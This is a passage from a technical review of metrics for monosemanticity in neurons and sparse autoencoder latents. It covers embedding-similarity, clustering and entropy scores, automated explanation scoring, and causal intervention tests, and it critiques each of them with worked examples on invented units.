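With CLIP as the encoder, the original neurons score twice as high as the better SAE does with DINOv2. This is because CLIP's embeddings fall within a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity between images from a 100-class dataset and got 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. When they used these models as encoders, the MS of the same SAEs was also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

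A correction like the one for purity removes much of this inflation. The average similarity of all images, s̄, takes the place of the chance level:

corrected MS = (MS − s̄) / (1 − s̄)

When the original neurons' scores serve as an estimate of s̄, the Matryoshka SAE gets 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP, a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.39.

The inflation matters less when the scores are only used to rank units under a single encoder. In the human study, scores based on CLIP agreed with participants about as often as scores based on DINOv2, and the agreement rates differed by at most six percentage points in any group of questions.

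The score depends on which similarities the encoder captures. If it represents objects well and colours badly, a latent for red things will get a low score even if it fires consistently. The score may also be circular when the encoder is the model under study, as in some of Filus and Pokuciński's comparisons. Each latent corresponds to a direction in that model's embeddings, so images that activate the same latent are likely to have similar embeddings even if a person would see nothing in common.

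### Comparing sets of active latents

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which needs neither labels nor an encoder and uses the SAE's other latents to describe each image. It is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled similarity in terms of the features that two objects share and those that only one of them has.

To compute it, the scorer first counts a latent as active on an image if its activation exceeds its own average on the training data. Each image then has a set of active latents. For two images with sets X and Y, the similarity is

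|X ∩ Y| / (|X ∩ Y| + α|X \ Y| + β|Y \ X|)

where X \ Y contains the latents active only on the first image, and Y \ X those active only on the second. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes this the same as intersection-over-union. The TMS of a latent is the average over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which it is active. If two images each have ten active latents and share six, for example, their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43.

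Two images that activate the latent being scored always share at least that latent, so their similarity has a minimum that depends on how many latents are active per image. The minimum is 1/19 (0.053) with ten active latents and 1/127 (0.008) with 64. This difference is large for a score that averaged 0.084 in one of the SAEs tested. Filus and Pokuciński found that one type of SAE scored much higher with ten active latents than with more, and the higher minimum may account for part of that advantage.

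TMS and MS ranked latents similarly in SAEs trained on DINOv3, with a correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18. For SAEs trained on CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The researchers attribute the weaker agreement to CLIP's anisotropy, but all 18 of these SAEs used the same encoder, so the wide range must have another cause. The lowest values all came from SAEs with about ten active latents.

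They also tested whether the scores predict the effect of deleting latents. For each SAE, they trained a classifier on the latents' activations, deleted the most important latent for a class, and recorded how far accuracy on that class fell. These are the correlations between an SAE's average score and the fall in accuracy, across 18 SAEs per model:

| Model | TMS | MS |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
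| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

TMS did better only for CLIP. Sparsity might explain some of these correlations, because sparser SAEs tend to have a higher TMS, and deleting one latent out of 10 probably does more damage than deleting one out of 64.

TMS avoids the encoder's biases, but it depends on the rest of the dictionary. If a larger SAE replaces one latent for feathers with five narrower ones, two images of birds may no longer share an active feather latent. The TMS of a "bird wings" latent could then fall even though it fires on exactly the same images, while its MS would stay the same. TMS is therefore less suitable for comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

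### Shared context and shared meaning

Filus and Pokuciński illustrate their approach with a latent for bird wings. Images that activate it will often also contain beaks and feathers, so they will share many other active latents. The score therefore treats shared context as a sign of shared meaning. MS does much the same because it embeds the whole image, not only the part to which the unit responded.

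But a unit with one meaning can still score low if it fires in many contexts. A latent for the colour red might fire on tomatoes, fire engines and sunsets, which have little else in common. In the invented dataset, a unit that detected the word "yesterday" in texts on all four topics would have an MS of about 0.24, the same as a unit firing at random. The style latents that Lim and colleagues found might also score low if the encoder mainly represents objects.

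The score can also be too high. A unit that responded to both goalposts and referees would get a high score because they appear in the same photographs, even though they are different things. Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge that TMS is best suited to natural images, where concepts tend to have a typical context.

Alshami and colleagues reduce the influence of context by comparing only parts of images. For each image, an attribution method estimates how much each region contributed to the unit's activation. They weight DINOv2's features by these estimates and average them over the image to get one embedding for the relevant region. Their score, semantic coherence, is the average similarity of these embeddings. This should help with the goalposts and referees if the attribution method finds the right regions, but it won't help with a latent for redness unless the encoder represents colour.

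A high similarity score is therefore better evidence than a low one. Few units that fire on plainly unrelated inputs score high, whereas a low score might mean that the unit has several meanings or that it has one meaning the encoder doesn't capture.

### Entropy of written descriptions

Average similarity doesn't distinguish a unit with two distinct meanings from a unit with one vague meaning. Two other scores are meant to identify the separate meanings, using only the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.

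*CoE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model that can read images to name what each input shows. Its score, the Concept Polysemanticity Entropy, or CPE (Alshami and colleagues write "Polysemantic"), is calculated in five steps.

1. Collect the N image patches that most strongly activate the unit.
2. Have the language model describe each patch with Q short phrases, choosing from 13 kinds of property such as object, colour, texture and position. Its instructions are to look first for what the patches have in common.
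3. Merge phrases that mean the same, using a second model that judges whether one phrase implies another.
4. If fewer than N different phrases remain, add dummy phrases, each with a count of 1, to bring the number up to N.
5. Divide each phrase's count by the total to get its share pᵢ, then compute the entropy and divide it by its maximum:

CPE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log(number of phrases, including dummies)

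A higher CPE means more meanings. The researchers report an average of 13 distinct phrases per unit in the image classifier ResNet152.

The dummy phrases correct a flaw in the CPE but leave it with a narrow range of scores. Suppose all 15 patches for a unit get the same three phrases, "football", "grass" and "player". Because the three phrases are equally common, the CPE without dummies would be 1, the worst possible score, even though the unit is perfectly consistent. Adding 12 dummies lowers it to 0.70. But a unit whose 45 phrases are all different also scores 1, so the best and worst cases differ by only 0.30.

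This may be one reason Alshami and colleagues, who used 15 images per unit, got high CPE scores for all five models they tested. They blame other limitations, namely that a phrase can cover things that look quite different and that the score depends on the threshold that decides which part of each image the language model sees.

### Counting visual clusters

Their alternative, the Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS), replaces the phrases with clusters of embeddings. For each unit, they take the 15 images that activate it most strongly and compute the same region embeddings as for semantic coherence. They then group the embeddings using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, separately for each number of clusters from two to six.

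They judge each division by its silhouette score. If a is an embedding's average distance from the others in its own cluster, and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The average silhouette over all embeddings is close to 1 if the clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if the division is arbitrary. A unit's score is its highest average silhouette across the divisions, and the unit counts as polysemantic if this score reaches a threshold τ. The VPS of a model is the share of its units that count as polysemantic.

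The distance between two embeddings of length 1 is √(2 − 2s), where s is their cosine similarity. The similarities assumed earlier give distances of 0.63 within a subtopic and 1.0 between football and tennis. Unit A's activations are all equally strong, so the 15 texts scored are a random pick and will almost certainly include both sports. Dividing them by sport gives a silhouette of (1.0 − 0.63)/1.0, or 0.37, which makes Unit A polysemantic at a threshold of 0.1. Unit B is not polysemantic, because its 15 strongest texts are all about football and any division of them is arbitrary. Unit C is polysemantic, but only because its strongest texts include both baking and grilling.

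The threshold therefore determines how different two groups must be to count as separate meanings, much as the level of detail does in a concept list, so Alshami and colleagues report the score for a range of thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1, the VPS of the five models on 5,000 everyday photographs ranged from 33% to 65%.

Anisotropy should affect VPS less than MS. If an encoder shrinks all distances by the same factor, a and b shrink together, so the silhouette stays the same. When Alshami and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with two other encoders, the two models built on Matryoshka SAEs still had the lowest VPS at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1 on all three datasets. At higher thresholds, some rankings changed.

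They also asked 45 people to judge how polysemantic 60 units were. The correlation with these judgments was 0.51 for VPS and 0.18 for CPE, which favours VPS. However, the reported p-values are 0.023 for VPS and 0.002 for CPE, and the stronger correlation should have the smaller p-value if both were calculated on the same units. With 60 units, a correlation of 0.18 would have a p-value of about 0.18. Either the two correlations come from different samples or one of the figures is wrong, so the comparison needs checking.

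## Scoring with automatically written explanations

A language model, the explainer, can also read inputs that activate a unit and describe in a sentence what they have in common. Another model, the judge, uses that sentence to predict the unit's activity on new inputs, and the unit's score depends on how accurate those predictions are. The method needs no concept list, because the explainer can use any words, and it works for dictionaries with far more latents than people could inspect. Researchers often treat a high score as a sign that the unit is monosemantic.

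### What the explainer reads

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source pipeline of this kind for SAE latents. They recorded activations on 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they gave the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the latent fired, with the activating tokens marked. Explaining a million latents this way costs about $200.

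If the passages shown to the explainer all come from the latent's strongest activations, the explanation is concise and specific but predicts weaker activations poorly. If they come from the whole range, it covers more cases but is sometimes too broad to be useful. Given the 40 strongest examples for the invented Unit B, the explainer would write "football". A random 40 would include about 16 baking texts, so it might write "football or baking".

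The choice of explainer matters less once the model is good enough. Explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than Llama's, and both did about as well as human-written ones.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The best-known way to test an explanation is simulation, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). As Zhang and Wang describe the procedure, GPT-4 explains a neuron from five of its top excerpts, with activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Given only this explanation and new excerpts, it then predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The OpenAI team explained all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL this way, and only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more.

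Predicting a value for every token is expensive. Paulo and colleagues argue that it is also mostly unnecessary for latents, which are silent on almost every input, so that most of the variation lies in whether they fire at all. They propose two yes-or-no tests:

- In detection, the judge decides whether a passage activates the latent anywhere.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage have markers around them, and the judge decides whether the markers are in the right places.

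With Llama as the judge and 100 passages per latent, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing. Simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on how the judge produces its predictions.

Detection and fuzzing fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both. Suppose a latent fires on the word "the", but only in recipes, and the explanation is "the word 'the'". A judge would do well at fuzzing, because the explanation picks out the right tokens, but badly at detection, because nearly every passage where the latent doesn't fire also contains "the".

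Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted passages that activated the latents. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection, which need less compute, seem to find bad explanations at least as well as simulation does. But the ratings measure how well an explanation fitted a passage, so they don't show whether the latent had one meaning.

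### FADE's separate measures

A single score doesn't reveal why an explanation failed. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures instead:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes new texts from the explanation, and these should activate the unit more strongly than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness.** The judge rates whether natural texts contain the concept, and those that do should activate the unit more strongly than those that don't.
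- **Purity.** Among the same rated texts, the strongest activations should all fall on texts with the concept.
- **Faithfulness.** Changing the unit's activation should make the model write more about the concept, which is a causal test.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that a random text with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random text without it. (Ties should count as half, since many latents are at zero on both.)

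One unit in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the explanation was close to the truth, but clarity was low because most new sentences about belts don't use the expression. The explanation needs correcting, but the unit may be perfectly monosemantic.

FADE's purity is the average precision, which takes the precision at every possible activation threshold and weights it by the recall gained there. Unlike the share of the firing set that carries a label, it falls when a unit misses instances of its concept. On all 1,000 invented texts, Unit A would get 0.40 for "sport", and Unit B would get 0.55 for "football or baking".

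The separate measures exposed a weakness in simulation scoring, which did not identify the purer units. Puri and colleagues took published explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10% with the highest simulation scores. These were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity.

The study also shows that a weak explainer can lower explanation scores substantially. Average purity was 0.35 with a 1-billion-parameter explainer and 0.73 with GPT-4o. Studies disagree on how dictionary size affects scores. Puri and colleagues got lower scores on all four measures for an SAE with 65,000 latents than for one with 16,000, and suggest that narrower concepts are harder to put into words. Paulo and colleagues found that larger SAEs scored higher. Neither result is strong evidence about monosemanticity, because a latent can become narrower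 and harder to describe at the same time.

### Intruder tests

The quality of the explanation doesn't affect the score if the judge works directly from examples. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, show the judge five passages, four that activate a latent and one intruder that doesn't, and ask it to find the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. A latent can score highly even if nobody can say what its passages have in common, as long as the pattern is recognisable.

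The authors took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model and averaged 65%. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the authors' scores. This is better agreement than Paulo and colleagues found for any explanation-based score, although here the people and the model did the same task.

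The four activating passages always come from the same tenth of the latent's activation distribution. This allows separate scores for weak and strong activations, but it can hide a second meaning. Unit B's football and baking activations differ in strength, so the judge would never see them together. If the judge recognises every subtopic and guesses when the intruder matches the others, Unit B scores 0.94. Unit A scores 0.83, because about a fifth of the texts that do not activate it are about sport.

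A variation on the test would detect Unit B. All five passages activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different tenth of the activation distribution. If the latent has the same meaning at every strength, the intruder should be found about 20% of the time, by chance. When the intruder came from the weakest tenth and the other passages from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. Many latents therefore respond to something different when they are barely active, which could be a second concept or a weaker instance of the same one.

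### Ranking three examples

Yes-or-no tests discard the strength of the activation. Zhang and Wang keep it in their Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), which has the judge rank three examples. For each latent, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the sequences that activate the latent, and leave it out if there are fewer than 80.
2. Give the 20 strongest to the explainer, without the activation values, and ask for one sentence of at most 15 words.
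3. Sort the other sequences into groups with high, medium and low activation.
4. Show the judge one example from each group and the explanation, and ask it to rank the three by activation strength.
5. Repeat this for 20 questions. The score is the share of questions in which all three examples are in the right order.

Random guessing gives a score of 1/6, or about 17%. Every question includes a strong and a weak example, so a rarely active latent gets the same kind of test as one that is almost always active. The "dominance" in the name is a latent's average share of the total activation. The researchers use it to choose which latents to sample, but it does not affect an individual latent's score.

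Zhang and Wang checked the ranking test on 80 synthetic features with three known activation levels (high, middle and zero). Each feature had a correct explanation and a wrong one that swapped the high and middle levels. The ranking test gave the correct explanation a higher score for all 80 features. Predicting binned magnitudes, as in simulation, scored the correct explanation higher for 67 features, and each of the three yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22.

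Ranking's advantage over the yes-or-no methods is less impressive than it looks, because both explanations correctly identify which inputs activate the feature, and a test that only checks for firing cannot distinguish them. Two of the yes-or-no methods scored the wrong explanation higher more often than the right one, which suggests that something in the wording misled the judge. The experiment shows that ranking is sensitive to activation strength, but it does not test whether ranking detects a second meaning.

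For Unit B, it probably wouldn't. The explainer's 20 texts would all be about football, so its explanation would be "football". Of the remaining 80 texts on which the unit fires, the half with the higher activations is about football and the rest are about baking. A judge given this explanation would correctly rank the baking text last every time, and would make errors only when ordering two football texts with equal activations. The more complete explanation, "football or baking", would score lower, because it gives the judge no basis for ranking baking last. Unit A would get no score, because it fires on only 50 texts.

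### Why a good score need not mean one concept

The main obstacle to using explanations as a measure of monosemanticity is that they can contain the word "or". The next table gives the invented units' scores for several explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of firing texts that the judge predicts will activate the unit and the share of silent texts that it predicts won't. The correlation is the simulation score. Both assume a judge that recognises every topic and takes "strongly" to mean 3 and "weakly" to mean 1.

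| Unit | Explanation | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "sport" | 0.895 | 0.397 |
| B | "football" | 0.764 | 0.632 |
| B | "football or baking" | 0.917 | 0.523 |
| B | "football strongly, baking weakly" | 0.917 | 0.645 |
| C | "cooking most, then science, politics and sport" | – | 1.000 |

"Football or baking" covers all 100 texts on which Unit B fires and wrongly includes 150 of the 900 on which it doesn't fire, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 750/900)/2, or 0.917. "Sport" covers all 50 of Unit A's texts but wrongly includes 200 of the other 950, which gives 0.895. Unit B scores higher, even though it fires on two unrelated topics, because its explanation wrongly includes fewer texts.

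Simulation scores rank the units in reverse order of purity. Unit C's correlation is perfect because one sentence can list all four topics in order of strength. Its balanced accuracy is undefined because it is always active. Omitting baking from Unit B's explanation lowers the correlation only from 0.645 to 0.632, so a simulation score would barely change if the explainer missed that topic.

Zhang and Wang make the general argument. What an explanation score measures is lift:

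lift = average score with the explanation − average score of an uninformative prediction

Positive lift means that the explanation helps predict the unit, regardless of how many concepts the explanation contains. A unit that responds to five unrelated things can score as well as a unit that responds to one, if the explanation lists all five. Zhang and Wang conclude that explanation scores alone can't support a claim of monosemanticity. Puri and colleagues explicitly allow a unit in FADE to encode entirely unrelated topics if the explanation covers them all.

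The argument seems correct, and a low score is no more conclusive than a high one. The explainer may have missed the pattern, or the unit may have a single role that is easier to describe by its effect on the output than by its inputs. An explanation score is best understood as a measure of how predictable a unit's activations are from a short text.

### Limiting the length

One way to prevent explanations from listing separate concepts is to limit their length. DAME's 15-word limit serves this purpose, but a short list such as "football or baking" still fits within it. The explanations also averaged 23 words despite the instruction.

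Zhang and Wang tested the effect of the limit on 2,240 latents from 28 SAEs:

| Words allowed | Average words written | Questions ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% |

Longer explanations helped only a little, perhaps because few of the latents had further meanings to list. It may also be that 23 words were already enough to list a latent's meanings, or that the other meanings did not appear in the 20 strongest examples, the only ones given to the explainer.

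Limiting the number of concepts in an explanation would serve the purpose better. If Unit B's explanation may contain only one concept, the best choice is "football", and its balanced accuracy falls to 0.764, well below Unit A's 0.895. But Unit A scores higher only because English has a word for football and tennis together and no common word for football and baking. If the explainer had to choose among the eight subtopics, Unit A's best single-concept explanation would score 0.697, and adding the second sport would raise its score by more than adding baking raises Unit B's. The limit therefore brings back the problem of choosing a concept list, because the scores depend on which concepts the explainer's vocabulary includes.

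### Several descriptions per unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) scores a unit by generating several descriptions of it and comparing them. The method samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, embeds them and groups them into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster. The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions, so, despite the name, a low score indicates a polysemantic unit.

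The descriptions of one neuron in GPT-2 XL covered several unrelated things. Their PRISM similarity score was 0.38, and seven people rated their coherence at 0.40. All five descriptions of an SAE latent in Gemma mentioned time, and both the similarity score and the human rating were high. The human study covered only eight units, but it suggests that the similarity score roughly matches people's judgment of the descriptions.

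PRISM's other main result is weaker than it looks. Kopf and colleagues tested whether texts written from a description activated the unit more than random texts did, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for OpenAI's single explanations. But choosing the best of five gives PRISM an advantage, and the average over all five was 0.65. For Gemma's SAE latents, even the best description averaged only 0.54, below the 0.58 of an existing method that writes just one description.

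The number of clusters is also fixed, so every unit gets five descriptions. This is harmless for a unit with one meaning if the descriptions are similar, but a unit with eight meanings gets too few. The top 1% of Unit B's activations contains no baking examples, so PRISM would probably classify it as monosemantic.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. A language model first writes a broad explanation that includes every plausible pattern. Another splits it into separate conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #", and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings. The system then takes one condition from each group and rewrites it up to five times, keeping the versions whose predictions correlate best with the neuron's activations.

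Across 12 layers in three language models, the average neuron had between 2.2 and 5.5 groups. Rewriting raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, but the only numerical comparison is with the same system without rewriting, so it is unclear how much the multiple descriptions helped.

The number of groups is also an unreliable count of meanings, because the algorithm clusters sentences rather than activations. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and the names of towns anywhere. These describe one concept at three levels of detail. Counting them as three meanings would make the neuron look polysemantic, even though an ordinary single explanation, "names of U.S. cities", describes it quite well.

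### One label for many latents

An accurate explanation of a monosemantic unit may not distinguish it from other units. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined the labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 SAE latents from two language models. There were 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times.

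Identifying one latent among 722 takes 9.5 bits, and the label supplies 6.65 of them on average. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven latents.

These figures probably overstate the problem within a single dictionary. The "plural nouns" latents come from 18 layers, and several layers of a model can be expected to track whether a noun is plural. McCann expects duplicate labels to be more common when language models write them, but did not measure this. The total of 722 also needs checking, because the two models contribute 470 and 277 entries with one duplicate, which makes 746.

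Unit A fires on 50 of the 250 sport texts, and the same label would fit a second unit that fired on the other 200. Both explanations could be true, but a researcher could not use them to decide which unit to monitor.

McCann proposes discrimination scoring to test this. For each latent, the scorer finds others that fire on many of the same texts, then collects texts that activate only one latent of each pair. The judge uses the explanation to tell which texts belong to the latent being scored. An explanation that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. The test would take roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, and McCann has not yet run it. Another proposal, which needs less compute, is to divide the detection score by the number of latents with the same label. This seems too crude, because it would reduce the score of an accurate "plural nouns" label to about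 a hundredth of its original value.

### Rare latents

Many latents fire too rarely to test. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. On text closer to the SAE's training data, 15% fired fewer than 200 times and 1% never fired. An average explanation score therefore usually excludes some latents, and how many depends on the dataset.

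Random sampling makes the problem worse. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of all tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. A judge given the incomplete explanation "Socrates" would then correctly predict no activation on every token.

Most researchers test an explanation on equal numbers of passages that activate the latent and passages that don't. This hides false alarms, much as an over-represented concept inflates purity. If a latent fires on one passage in 10,000, an explanation can have a balanced accuracy of 0.995 even though only about 1% of the passages that fit it activate the latent.

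Scoring on random passages most inflates the scores of explanations that are too broad. Zhang and Wang cite an example from OpenAI researchers of a latent that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop" but is explained as just "stop". Few random passages contain the word, so the explanation scores well. Testing it on passages that contain "stop" but don't make the latent fire would reveal the mistake.

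### Trained and random networks

A high score also doesn't show that the latent reflects anything the model has learned. McCann reports that Heap, Lawson and colleagues found similar explanation scores for SAEs fitted to trained transformers and to transformers with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

Single-token latents may account for some of this. They were common in the SAE that Bricken and colleagues fitted to a model with shuffled weights, and a latent that fires only on one token, such as "span", is very easy to explain and test.

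Explanation scores, like scores for logical formulas, need a comparison with scores from an untrained network, using the same explainer, judge and passages. If the trained network's latents average 0.80 and the untrained network's average 0.78, the 0.80 is almost no evidence that the trained network's latents result from training.

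## Scoring what happens when the unit is changed

Almost all the scores so far depend on what makes a unit fire, not on what the unit then does. But *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* includes a single causal role in its definition of monosemanticity, and treats a coherent firing set only as evidence of monosemanticity. Causal scores test the role directly. The researcher changes a unit's activation while the model runs, and the unit scores well if the change affects only one concept.

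### Changes and controls

Researchers change a unit in four main ways:

- Zeroing sets its activation to 0 on every input. (For an expert, this means removing it from the model.)
- Dampening multiplies the activation by a number below 1, which may depend on how strong the activation is.
- Raising, or steering, pushes the activation above its usual value.
- Swapping replaces the activation with the one the unit has on a different input.

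After changing the unit, researchers measure how much the model's accuracy drops on the target concept and on the other concepts, or how much its confidence drops, where confidence is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Many also measure perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

A drop in performance after a unit is removed means little without a control, because removing any frequently active unit does some damage. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares each latent with others that fire about equally often, and calls it causal only if its effect is large, exceeds theirs and is specific to the target concept. The firing rates have to match because most latents in a dictionary are inactive on any given input, so almost any active latent would look important compared with randomly chosen ones.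 *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing its control latents only from those that responded at least once to the difference between the test inputs.

### Two formulas for specificity

Fereidouni and colleagues score an intervention by a difference:

difference = drop on the target − average drop on the other concepts

An alternative is the share of the total damage that falls on the target:

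share on target = drop on the target / sum of the drops on all concepts

Suppose that changing the invented units lowers the model's accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points, and that the target is sport:

| Change | Sport | Cooking | Politics | Science | Difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Unit A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Zero Unit B | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.57 |
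| Zero Unit C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Zero Unit C only when its activation is near 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1.0 |

Unit B scores higher than Unit A on the difference but lower on the share. Unit B's 15 points of damage to cooking lower its difference by only 5, because the average spreads them over three topics. With 14 topics, as in DBpedia, they would lower it by about 1. The difference therefore favours units with large effects, especially when the concept list is long.

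The share of the total drop that falls on one concept does not reflect how large the drop is. If changing a unit lowered performance on sport by a tenth of a point and affected nothing else, the unit would have a perfect score. The share also stops making sense if the change improves the model on some concepts, because the gains cancel part of the damage. It is still the better measure of whether a unit has one role, provided that the effect clearly exceeds a control's. The raw drops are more useful to someone who wants to suppress a concept.

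Unit C moves from the worst score to the best when the intervention takes activation strength into account, so the score depends on the intervention as well as the unit.

### Suppressing concepts in Gemma and DeepSeek

Fereidouni and colleagues tested this on the same models, SAEs and datasets that they used for separability. They changed many units at once in the model's last layer, only at the token where the model gives its answer, and compared five methods:

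- Full masking zeroes the units that are most active for the concept.
- Range masking zeroes the same units, but only when their activation is in the range typical of the concept.
- Adaptive dampening works in the same range but reduces the activation by an amount that depends on its distance from the concept's mean.
- AURA measures how well each unit distinguishes the concept from the others, and dampens the unit by a fixed factor based on the result.
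- Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), the researchers' own method, chooses a new factor for each activation.

If f_c(x) says how common activation x is for concept c, APP multiplies x by

1 − f_target(x) / Σ f_c(x)

An activation that occurs only with the target falls to zero, while one that is equally common for all four topics falls by a quarter. APP does not change activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's mean. The last row of the table above describes the effect it would have on Unit C.

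The next table shows how often Gemma's SAEs had a higher difference score than its neurons. Each measure has 20 comparisons (four SAEs on five datasets).

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| APP | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Adaptive dampening | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Range masking | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Full masking | 15 | 4 | 19 |

Whether latents allow more precise control than neurons thus depends on the intervention. The SAEs' advantage is largest with AURA and APP, the two methods that account for how a unit behaves on the other concepts. Full masking ignores this and can be very destructive. For word classes, masking latents in one large SAE lowered accuracy by 67.6 points on both the target class and the others. On DeepSeek, however, full masking favoured the SAE in all ten comparisons, so its poor result on Gemma may not be general.

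The result also depends on the formula applied to the raw drops. For accuracy under APP, the SAEs score higher in 19 of 20 comparisons on the difference but only 11 of 20 on the share. On AG News, for example, applying APP to Gemma's neurons lowered accuracy by 35.6 points on the target topic and by an average of 0.8 on the others. Applying it to the large SAE with 93 active latents lowered accuracy by 62.4 and 2.2 points. The SAE has the higher difference, but its share is slightly lower (0.90 compared with 0.94). With AURA, the SAEs score higher in 19 of 20 comparisons on the share as well. The evidence that latents allow more specific suppression is therefore good for AURA, but with APP some of the advantage comes from a larger drop on the target.

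Side effects can also increase the difference. When full masking suppressed emotions in DeepSeek's SAE, confidence fell by 0.329 on the target emotion and rose by 0.415 on the others. This gave a difference of 0.744, the highest of the five methods, although an ideal intervention would have left confidence on the other emotions unchanged.

Separability predicted the difference in accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 for the average of the four partial methods and 0.66 for full masking. But these correlations pool neurons with latents, and latents score higher on both measures, so the correlation might be much weaker among SAEs alone.

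### Deleting latents from a classifier

When Filus and Pokuciński deleted a classifier's most important latent for a class, the TMS and MS both predicted the damage fairly well. They repeated the test with up to 32 latents at a time, taking those with the largest weights for the class. These are the correlations for the larger deletions:

| Model | Score | 4 latents | 16 latents | 32 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
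| DINOv3 | TMS | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| DINOv3 | MS | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | TMS | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| CLIP | MS | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| BLIP2 | TMS | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BLIP2 | MS | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Neither score is consistently better. For CLIP, both lose their predictive power when many latents are removed, which Filus and Pokuciński attribute partly to weak classifiers. With ten active latents per image, the CLIP classifiers were only 56–72% accurate before any latents were removed, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

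These correlations support the two scores less strongly than they appear to. The researchers measured damage only to the target class, so a deletion that harmed every class equally would count as a success. They also measured the damage in a classifier trained on the latents, and CLIP itself may use the same information differently or not at all. Finally, the correlations compare averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show that deleting the highest-scoring latents within an SAE does the most specific damage.

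### What activates a unit and what it does

A unit in the middle of a network has both causes and effects, and these need not involve the same concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately for 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent, they first estimated which 20 tokens its direction promotes most, by passing the direction straight through the model's output weights. They then computed two scores:

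- The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.
- The output score is the increase in the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, weighted by its rank, when the latent is raised by a large amount on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, many had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Raising its activation moderately had no visible effect, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising its activation produced a fluent sentence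 about a girl's messy hair.

But a latent with a low input score can still have a clear input meaning. One that fires on words likely to come before "hair" could have a coherent firing set but score 0, because it doesn't promote those words. The study shows that latents often promote different tokens from the ones they fire on, but not that either the input or the output meaning is missing.

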